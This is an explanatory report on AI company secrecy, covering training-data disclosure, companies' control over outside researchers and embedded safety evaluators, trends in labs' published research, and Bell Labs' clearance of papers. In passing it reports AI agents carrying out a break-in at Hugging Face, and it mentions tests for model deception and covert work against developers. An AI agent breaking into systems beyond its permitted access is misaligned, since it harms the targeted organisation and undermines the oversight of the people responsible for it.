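For now, researchers often have to infer what is in the training data from clues such as the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by repeatedly joining the most common pair of characters or word parts in a sample of text, so the order of the joins reflects what was in the sample. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used them to estimate that GPT-3.5's data was about 63% code, and that GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text and 7.4% books. These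 estimates describe the sample used to build the tokenizer, and a company can train the model itself on a different mix.

Secrecy also makes experiments less reliable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tests how much of certain books Llama models can reproduce. The researchers knew, partly from the lawsuit, that Meta had trained the first three generations of Llama on Books3. For comparison they also needed an old novel that Meta had definitely not used, but they didn't have enough information to identify one. They used a book from 2025 instead, which they considered an imperfect substitute because a new book can quote older text.

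### Developers that release everything

A few developers still let anyone inspect their data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens, and trained its OLMo models on it. Outsiders can search such a collection for a particular book, or check whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose, but it doesn't let outsiders make these checks.

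Releasing the training text is legally riskier than naming it, because the developer then distributes copies as well as making them. A nonprofit with no chatbot to sell has a better fair use argument than Meta and is a less tempting target for a lawsuit, but it isn't immune.

EleutherAI, the group behind the Pile, and its collaborators tried to remove the risk in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or under an open licence. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it and reported that these were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This is good evidence that a developer can publish all its data and still build a useful small model, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which need far more text than the Common Pile contains.

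## What control do companies have over outside researchers' papers?

Researchers outside a company don't need its approval to publish. But to study an AI company closely, they often need money, user data or access to an unreleased model, and a company that supplies these can ask for some control over the paper in return.

### From gifts to embedded evaluation

The table runs roughly from the weakest control to the strongest. The terms are typical ones, and individual contracts differ.

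| Relationship | Advance notice and review | Can the company remove confidential information? | Can it refuse publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | None | No | No |
| Sponsored research contract | Advance copy, commonly 30 to 90 days | Yes, if it supplied the information | No, at most research universities |
| Data or model access agreement | Varies, often an advance copy | Usually | Sometimes, and it can usually end the access |
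| Co-authorship with employees | The company's own pre-publication review | Yes | Only for its employees |
| Internship or joint appointment | The company's own review, for work done there | Yes | Yes, for work done there |
| Embedded evaluation | Advance copy of the report | Yes, sometimes including the evidence for a finding | Usually not the whole report, but it may rule out some subjects |

A company that funds research with a gift has no right to see the results. But it can decline to give again, so a researcher who hopes for more money has a reason to be tactful.

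Access agreements vary the most. Since the 1980s Oracle's licences have barred customers from publishing speed tests of its database without its consent. Oracle adopted the rule after David DeWitt, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, published unflattering results. A company can also withdraw researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising, saying their data collection broke its privacy rules. The researchers lost the use of Facebook's tools for searching adverts, though Facebook had no power to edit their papers.

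When outsiders write a paper with a company's employees, the company can control only its employees' participation. Google could not stop Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist, from publishing the "Stochastic Parrots" paper she wrote with Google employees. Google would have had more control if the paper had depended on an experiment at Google, because it would have owned the results.

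Interns usually sign the company's employment terms, so a doctoral student who spends a summer at an AI company may need the company's clearance before including that work in a thesis. Professors with joint appointments have a similar problem unless both employers agree in advance which projects belong to the company.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company on behalf of an outside organisation to assess the company's models. The company may have less power over the evaluator's conclusions than over an intern's paper. But it can approve who does the evaluation, provide their computers and decide what they see, so it has more control over the evidence than a sponsor normally has.

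### Why universities accept a delay but not a veto

Sponsors have two good reasons to read a university paper before it is published. They may want to file for a patent, and the draft may contain confidential information they shared with the researchers. A sponsor can deal with both issues within weeks.

University policies let research sponsors delay publication for a short time. MIT's standard research contract gives a sponsor 30 days to check a paper for patentable inventions and the sponsor's own confidential information. The University of California generally accepts delays of 60 to 90 days but does not let a sponsor make the final decision on what university researchers publish. Stanford's *Openness in Research* policy allows a short delay for patents or comments, unless there is reason at the outset to expect that the sponsor will try to suppress the results or impose substantive changes.

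A veto has no time limit, and a sponsor would be most tempted to use it on results it disliked. A veto could also leave a doctoral student without a thesis after years of work.

American universities also have a legal reason to refuse sponsors the power to block publication. Export rules exempt "fundamental research" that its authors are free to publish. A sponsor's review doesn't endanger the exemption if its only purpose is to protect patents or information that the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can block publication, the university may lose the exemption and need a government licence before some foreign students can work on the project.

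These policies have two gaps. They don't cover the nonprofit groups that now evaluate AI models, which have to negotiate their own terms. And a university that turns down a contract because it includes a veto has no way to make the company hand over data.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

The second gap mattered in a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics, who worked with researchers employed by Meta. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers gave some users a feed in date order instead of the one Facebook's algorithm chose. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political polarisation over three months.

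Meta controlled the raw data, and its employees ran the analyses on it. The academics could not examine individual users' records. The two sides agreed on the analyses and registered them publicly before seeing the results, which made it hard for either side to later drop an analysis whose results it disliked. The academics had the final say over the text. Meta could review the papers for privacy and legal problems but could not block them because it disliked the findings. Meta paid the project's costs, but the academics took no money from the company.

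Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur and published his conclusions in *Science* alongside the papers. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement. In his view, the academics had "independence by permission". They depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, which made it hard to request data they didn't know about.

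The academics could reply that their plans were registered, that they controlled the text and that they weren't paid. They explained that Meta had kept the raw data to protect users' privacy, and they deposited de-identified data in an archive at the University of Michigan so that others could check their work. These safeguards are a good answer to the suspicion that Meta softened the results, but a weaker answer to Wagner's worry about the questions that outsiders didn't know to ask.

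A later dispute gave his concern some support. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and his colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that reduced untrustworthy news. The experiment had therefore compared the date-ordered feed with a normal feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. The researchers who ran the experiment stood by their results, which they had already warned might not apply to other periods or versions of the algorithm.

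### METR's notes on independence

AI evaluators began publishing the terms of their access in 2025. That August, METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website.

METR attached a similar note to its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). In both reports, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the reports as robust oversight.

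METR's openness is useful because the contract differed so much from what happened in practice. An informal understanding works well as long as the findings are reassuring, as METR's mostly were. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept to the understanding if METR had concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI had little financial leverage over METR. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, but companies supply access and the tokens it needs to run their models. Losing that access would hurt METR more than losing a fee would hurt a consultant.

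OpenAI's comments had more effect on an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could read more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. They acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from the company, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They also wrote that they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they had identified. Readers can't tell whether the changes made the report fairer or gentler without seeing the earlier draft.

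### The promises of September 2026

After the break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, replied with a letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. It called for freedom to publish, access to company boards and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

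OpenAI's promise had exceptions from the start. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under the principles OpenAI published on September 22, a company would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them and could request redactions. The delay makes sense if criminals could exploit a flaw. If the evaluator finds that the company's own monitoring was poor, the delay is more a convenience for the company, which can announce that it has already solved the problem when the report comes out.

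Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

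Evaluators take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules can prevent careless disclosures to rivals, but they don't determine what a public report should include. Another of Reuters' sources said that the facts a company most wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

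According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies were still insisting on strict control on October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

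Anthropic's distinction is hard to defend. A newcomer may well misunderstand something technical, but the company could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets it block an accurate report. The rule is strictest for newcomers, who are least able to resist it because they have the least reputation to protect them in a dispute.

### Transluce's agreement with OpenAI

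On November 16 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has published the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to examine the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

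Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. The nonprofit has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions:

- OpenAI receives an advance copy and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This is somewhat like an appeal, except that the committee is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, not an outside body.

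If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses most of the deception by an unreleased model, it cannot publish that result. It can report the problem to the committee, repeat the experiment on a released model, and publish the second result if the same weakness appears. If the weakness appears only in the unreleased model, the public may not learn of it until OpenAI releases that model, and perhaps not even then.

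That restriction is probably the most serious in the agreement. A company's most capable models are often ones it has not released, and its own staff may already be using them to do research. OpenAI understandably wants to keep an upcoming product secret, but a ban on all results covers much more than the product's name and abilities.

### How Apollo Research's terms compare

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a statement containing the publication terms.

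| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI can ask to have removed | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Stated limit on redactions | None beyond those categories | OpenAI cannot request one simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information from talking to employees | No specific rule announced | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence |
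| Limits it can disclose | Refused access, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement |

Apollo's ban on redacting findings because they are unfavourable is worth having but would be hard to enforce. Most evidence of a problem inside OpenAI is confidential, so the company could nearly always justify removing it on that ground. Apollo would then have to persuade readers that it had found a problem without showing them the evidence.

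The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, which at least makes refusing awkward.

### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism has been about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Wagner had seen similar blind spots at Meta.

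Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence can't easily do so through Apollo. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact, which gives staff another reason for caution.

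OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. It said that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was also critical, saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources. Apollo's public criticism during the pilot is some evidence that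 OpenAI isn't controlling what Apollo says about the pilot's terms.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also questioned whether Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, belongs in the same category as the others. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but readers should not expect that to serve as an independent audit.

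Payment is a separate concern. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a Next Web headline that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the same announcement that such work should not operate this way. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it could both pay for a report and decide whether to approve it.

### How to read a redacted report

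Readers can still learn a lot from a redacted report if its authors state its limits. The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI use, with substantial uncertainty.

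METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential material from helping competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader can infer from this that an outside group with no fee at stake saw the evidence and reached these conclusions. The table also shows roughly what kinds of evidence are missing. Readers can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, which matters because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Those who trust METR's judgement have reason to take the finding seriously, but the public version contains little to persuade anyone else.

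If evaluators have the right to disclose redactions, readers can also put more trust in a report that mentions none. In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, 10 have cuts that seriously weaken their conclusions. If evaluators may not mention cuts, readers can't tell which reports are affected, and any one of them has a 10% chance of being misleading. If evaluators may mention serious cuts and do so nine times out of ten, 91 reports carry no warning and only one of those is seriously affected, so the chance for a report without a warning falls to about 1%. This reasoning explains why Apollo and Transluce insisted on the right to disclose redactions. That right doesn't help with subjects the evaluator never had permission to examine.

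An evaluator who has read the private version of a report can also warn readers about the public one. In August, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it described an overall speedup of more than two times as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but only someone with access to the private report could have shown how close the estimate was to a doubling.

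METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that disagreement, which is good evidence that the redactions did not simply remove criticism.

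The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic refused on December 4 to provide the full report or the omitted information, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

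## Has published research by leading labs declined?

Whether published research has declined depends on what you count. The most detailed public count by laboratory shows signs of a fall between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, but companies as a whole have posted more preprints every year since 2021. Conference papers come with more code and data than they did a decade ago, while reports on the best-known models disclose less.

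| What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Papers | A growing lab can publish more while withholding a larger part of its work |
| Papers per researcher | It falls when a lab hires engineers who were never going to write papers |
| Share of conference papers | It falls when universities submit more, even if companies submit as many as before |
| Detail per paper | It can fall while the number of papers rises |
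| Delay before release | Outsiders rarely know when the authors finished the work |

A lab's total number of papers can rise while the number per researcher falls. If a lab with 100 researchers publishes 50 papers a year, then doubles its staff and publishes 80, its total rises by 60% but its papers per researcher fall by 20%. Several labs have been growing quickly. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, according to Zeki's figures in Fortune (2026). If either company had published the same number of papers as the year before, it would probably have published fewer per researcher.

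A simple count also gives a minor paper the same weight as the Transformer paper. A *Science* article reposted by the blog (Roughly) Daily describes a 2026 study of AI start-ups by John Ioannidis and colleagues. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in their data, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. Many OpenAI employees aren't researchers, so these figures don't show how often its researchers publish. If OpenAI withheld a handful of important papers, the total number of papers would barely change.

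### The count by laboratory

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is about which risks companies study, but it also counts each laboratory's papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

The analysis used fractional counting, which credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Computer science papers can have dozens of authors at several institutions, so crediting each institution with a whole paper would count the same work several times.

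| Institution | Papers, fractional count | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

Strauss and colleagues report "some evidence of a broad-based decline" between 2023 and 2024. They chart yearly figures for 2020 to 2024, with a different scale for each institution, but do not state the size of any fall. Excluding Meta, Google DeepMind had the largest drop in both absolute and relative terms. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also had notable declines.

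Carnegie Mellon's count also fell, and company secrecy can't explain that because the university has no reviewers protecting Gemini. The method may have lowered many institutions' counts at once, for example if the database was slow to add recent papers. In that case, only the additional fall at Google would need a separate explanation, and its size is hard to estimate without the yearly numbers.

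Strauss and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline, which could both be true. DeepMind might be publishing less on purpose, to stay ahead of competitors, and it had also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that builds the Gemini product. They cite the *Financial Times* report on DeepMind's publication rules for the first reason, so their count adds evidence that output fell but no new evidence about the motive. The decline may also have an earlier cause, because their figures cover all of Google, where Dean had told researchers in February 2023 to let products use their findings first.

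### What the count could have missed

For most institutions, Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT" or "transformer". The search would miss a 2024 paper on Gemini that used none of these terms, as well as much of DeepMind's work in biology. Researchers' vocabulary changes quickly, so a count based on fixed keywords can drop because authors have started using other words.

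The rules for including papers also differed between companies. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and incomplete coverage of OpenAI, so Strauss and colleagues added material from both companies' websites, including research blog posts. They did not search Meta's website, and Meta's total of 64 is almost certainly too low. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but the data seem to include only an earlier version with no citation figures.

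Fractional counting can make more collaboration look like a decline in publishing. If Google's researchers write ten papers alone one year, and the next year write ten on which half the authors are from universities, Google's count falls from ten to five.

When a paper existed both as a preprint and in peer-reviewed form, Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version, which affects the paper's date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be. In studies that tested language models, the models were a median of 218 days old in preprints and 509 days old in conference proceedings. This 291-day gap compares different papers, so it does not measure the delay for any one of them. But it is longer than DeepMind's six-month embargo, and a similar gap could easily move a paper into another year.

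### Companies' share of conference papers

Companies' share of conference papers seems to have peaked before ChatGPT appeared. Gnewuch and colleagues measured the share of industry-funded papers at ten conferences and found that it was highest in 2020. Their sample doesn't include NeurIPS, a leading conference, because their database didn't cover it.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) avoided such gaps by taking authors' employers from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share of papers that companies and universities wrote together was steady until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and then declined. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2014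 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021.

The three studies defined an industry paper differently but found similar timing for the decline. It was already under way before Google's 2023 rules and DeepMind's embargo, so they can't have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they cite shows percentages, which can fall while the number of papers rises. The five conferences they studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. If a conference grows from 1,000 papers to 1,500 while the industry share falls from 30% to 25%, for example, the number of industry papers rises from 300 to 375.

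### The rise in preprints

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. The number written only by company researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025. The whole category grew at nearly the same rate, from 12,520 papers to 44,832, so the share written by companies alone was about 5.8% in both years. The number written by companies and universities together also rose, but their share fell from 20% to 17%.

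These figures make it unlikely that industry as a whole has cut back on publishing. They are much weaker evidence about the leading labs, because they include every company that posts a preprint. Papers from hundreds of new start-ups could easily hide a drop in DeepMind's output.

Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the authors' employers for 37% of the 2025 papers. They checked 50 unidentified papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest followed the same pattern. After this adjustment, company-only papers appeared to double between 2023 and 2024. Much of that increase seems to come from finding about seven company papers in the 2024 sample and three in the 2023 sample, a small difference that is weak evidence of a trend.

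Paper counts will become harder to interpret as AI writes more of the papers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 11 times the total that Strauss and colleagues credited to the company for more than five years. A 2026 count that included them would show an enormous rise in OpenAI's output, even if its economists were finding it harder to publish.

### Is there less detail in what appears?

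Papers at the main conferences have become more detailed. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Academic papers were better documented than industry papers until 2017, but since 2018 industry papers have more often been better documented. Over the whole period, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

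The language model checked whether a paper linked to its code, not whether the code was complete or worked. Coakley and colleagues also suggest that industry papers may have improved because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, which makes it easier to share the code. If so, companies' papers look more open partly because companies have become more selective about what they publish.

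Companies' flagship models often don't appear in conference papers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about things such as training data, computing power and the wages of people who label data.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

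The first score comes from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and the other two from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Changes in method affected both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to supply it, which prompted some to disclose more. For 2025 they added new questions and raised the standard for several old ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

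They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half, according to Stanford University (2025). These newcomers lowered the average but don't explain all of the fall. Even if all four had scored zero, the overall average would imply an average of about 58 for the other nine, the same as the 2024 average. The newcomers scored more than zero, so the other nine must have averaged less than that.

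Rankings are easier to compare across editions than scores, since all the companies in one edition face the same standard. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and the company had released no technical report for Llama 4. Rankings can't show whether the whole group became more secretive, but the missing Llama 4 report is a loss of information under any scoring system.

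Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier labs had also stopped reporting how many parameters, or adjustable values, their newest models have. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into training them.

A company can get a low transparency score and still publish hundreds of research papers. The index covers model reports and other disclosures, so it can't show whether the number of papers from Google has fallen.

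### An invented example: delay or ban?

Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate, and its reviewers consider 30 of them strategic. On January 1, it introduces either a six-month embargo on strategic papers or a permanent ban on publishing them.

The embargo delays strategic papers by six months, so those finished between July and December come out the following year. The lab therefore publishes 15 strategic papers and 70 others in the first year, then returns to 100 papers a year from the second. Under the ban, it never publishes more than 70 a year.

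| Period | No new rule | Six-month embargo | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, January to June | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Year 1, July to December | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Year 1, total | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Year 2, total | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Year 3, total | 100 | 100 | 70 |

For the first six months, the two rules have the same effect. After that, a lasting fall would suggest a ban and a recovery would suggest a delay, but only if nothing else changed. Yearly totals can also make an embargo hard to see. If the lab introduced it on October 1, the missing 15 papers would be split between two calendar years, so each year's total would fall by only 7 or 8.

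The chart by Strauss and colleagues ends in 2024, so it can't show whether Google's output recovered. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a newer lab-by-lab count using the same method.

Other events could produce the same patterns. Output might dip for a year because the lab moved staff to an urgent product launch or merged two teams. It might fall for good because the lab reassigned researchers permanently, lost its most productive authors or began to publish on its own blog. Review could also reduce output without anyone rejecting a paper, if researchers stop proposing studies they expect reviewers to reject.

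Growth in a lab's research can completely offset a ban's effect on the number of papers it publishes. If the lab expanded its research by 43%, from 100 finished papers to 143, it would withhold about 43 and still publish 100.

An embargo can also suppress some papers altogether, if another group publishes first and the authors decide theirs is no longer worth releasing. If this happened to 10 of the 30 strategic papers each year, the lab's output would settle at 90 papers a year, the same as if it had banned 10.

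A ban could even make the lab look more open. Suppose 42 of the 70 ordinary papers shared their code and none of the 30 strategic ones did. The ban would raise the share of the lab's papers that came with code from 42% to 60%, even though the lab released no more code than before.

### How to tell them apart

Counting papers on strategic and ordinary subjects separately would help explain any decline, because a general loss of staff should reduce both, while a rule on strategic papers should mainly reduce those. Universities working on the same subjects could serve as a comparison. Small numbers limit this approach. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only six company papers in more than five years on topics such as persuasion, flattery and addictive design, so one paper more or less could look like a trend.

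Delay may be easier to measure. The age of the models tested in a paper roughly indicates how long its release took. If the models in DeepMind's papers suddenly became six months older than those in similar university papers, an embargo would be a likely cause. The comparison with universities is essential because the typical age also changes for other reasons. *When Technology Outruns Science* reports a median model age for preprints of 142 days in 2023, 226 in 2024 and 307 in 2025, though the 2025 figure comes from only 17 preprints.

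Outsiders can also use patent records to check for publication delays. When a company patents an invention and also publishes a paper on it, the patent's priority date shows roughly when the work was ready. The Transformer paper came out 20 days after its priority date. A gap of six months or more across many recent papers would be a strong sign of delay. Patent applications take 18 months to become public, so outsiders can only now make this comparison for work from the first half of 2025.

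Neither method can detect papers that a company never released. To count those, outsiders would need to know how many manuscripts entered review each year, how many the company cleared and how long review took. A company that registers every draft, as Google did in PubApprove, should have most of these figures. No leading lab appears to publish them.

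## How did Bell Labs, IBM and Xerox PARC clear papers?

Managers and patent lawyers checked industrial scientists' papers decades before today's AI companies existed. The best-documented example is Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. IBM and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) faced more competition, so they are a better test of whether a company loses its advantage over competitors by publishing its research.

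### From memorandum to paper

In the 1960s, Bell Labs scientists wrote up almost any result as a technical memorandum, a numbered internal report with a list of the managers who should receive it. Noll (2015), an engineer there for most of the decade, writes in *Memories* that before such work was published, colleagues commented on the draft. A copy then went with a release form to the patent department and to senior managers in any area concerned with the subject, partly to avoid revealing a patentable invention too early.

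Talks at Bell Labs needed the same approval and usually a timed rehearsal, with the critics in the room. Noll found the criticism friendly but thorough, and recalls that outside scientists usually accepted work that had passed this review. Dean also wanted Google's internal review to be as rigorous as a journal's, but Gebru never learned who her critics were.

Bell Labs left some of its research unpublished. Noll remembers conferences at which someone from Bell Labs would tell a dismayed speaker that the company had done the same thing years before. Its scientists still got some credit for unpublished work, because memoranda counted in the annual review that set their pay, along with papers, talks and patents.

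Walter Brattain, who joined Bell Labs in 1929, described a less smooth process in an interview (American Institute of Physics, *Walter Brattain*, 1974). In the 1930s Oliver Buckley, a manager who later became the laboratory's president, held up an article about Brattain's work on copper oxide because he thought the company should avoid publishing too soon. Brattain estimated that the article waited about five years, even though it was meant only for the company's own magazine. He blamed the convictions of individual managers more than any rule.

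A paper went up the management line for clearance, which caused trouble when its authors worked in different departments. In the 1950s Walter Brattain of Bell Labs learned that a paper he had written with a colleague might have to go through both of their departments. He objected, and offered to send that paper through one department and the next through the other.

### The transistor's six months of secrecy

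Walter Brattain and John Bardeen demonstrated the first transistor to Bell Labs' managers on December 23, 1947. It could amplify an electrical signal, as a vacuum tube did, but was much smaller and used less power. Bell Labs kept the invention secret for six months.

| Date | Event | Days after demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| December 23, 1947 | Demonstration to managers | 0 |
| June 17, 1948 | Patent application | 177 |
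| June 23, 1948 | Briefing for military officers | 183 |
| June 30, 1948 | Public announcement | 190 |
| July 15, 1948 | Papers in *Physical Review* | 205 |
| October 3, 1950 | US patent | 1,015 |
| September 1951 and April 1952 | Symposia for companies with licences | More than 1,300 |

The patent work took up nearly all of the delay. Lawyers began documenting the invention within days of Christmas, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*. Bell Labs announced the transistor 13 days after the lawyers filed, based on the filing date on the museum's page *1947*. By comparison, the Transformer preprint appeared 20 days after Google's first patent filing.

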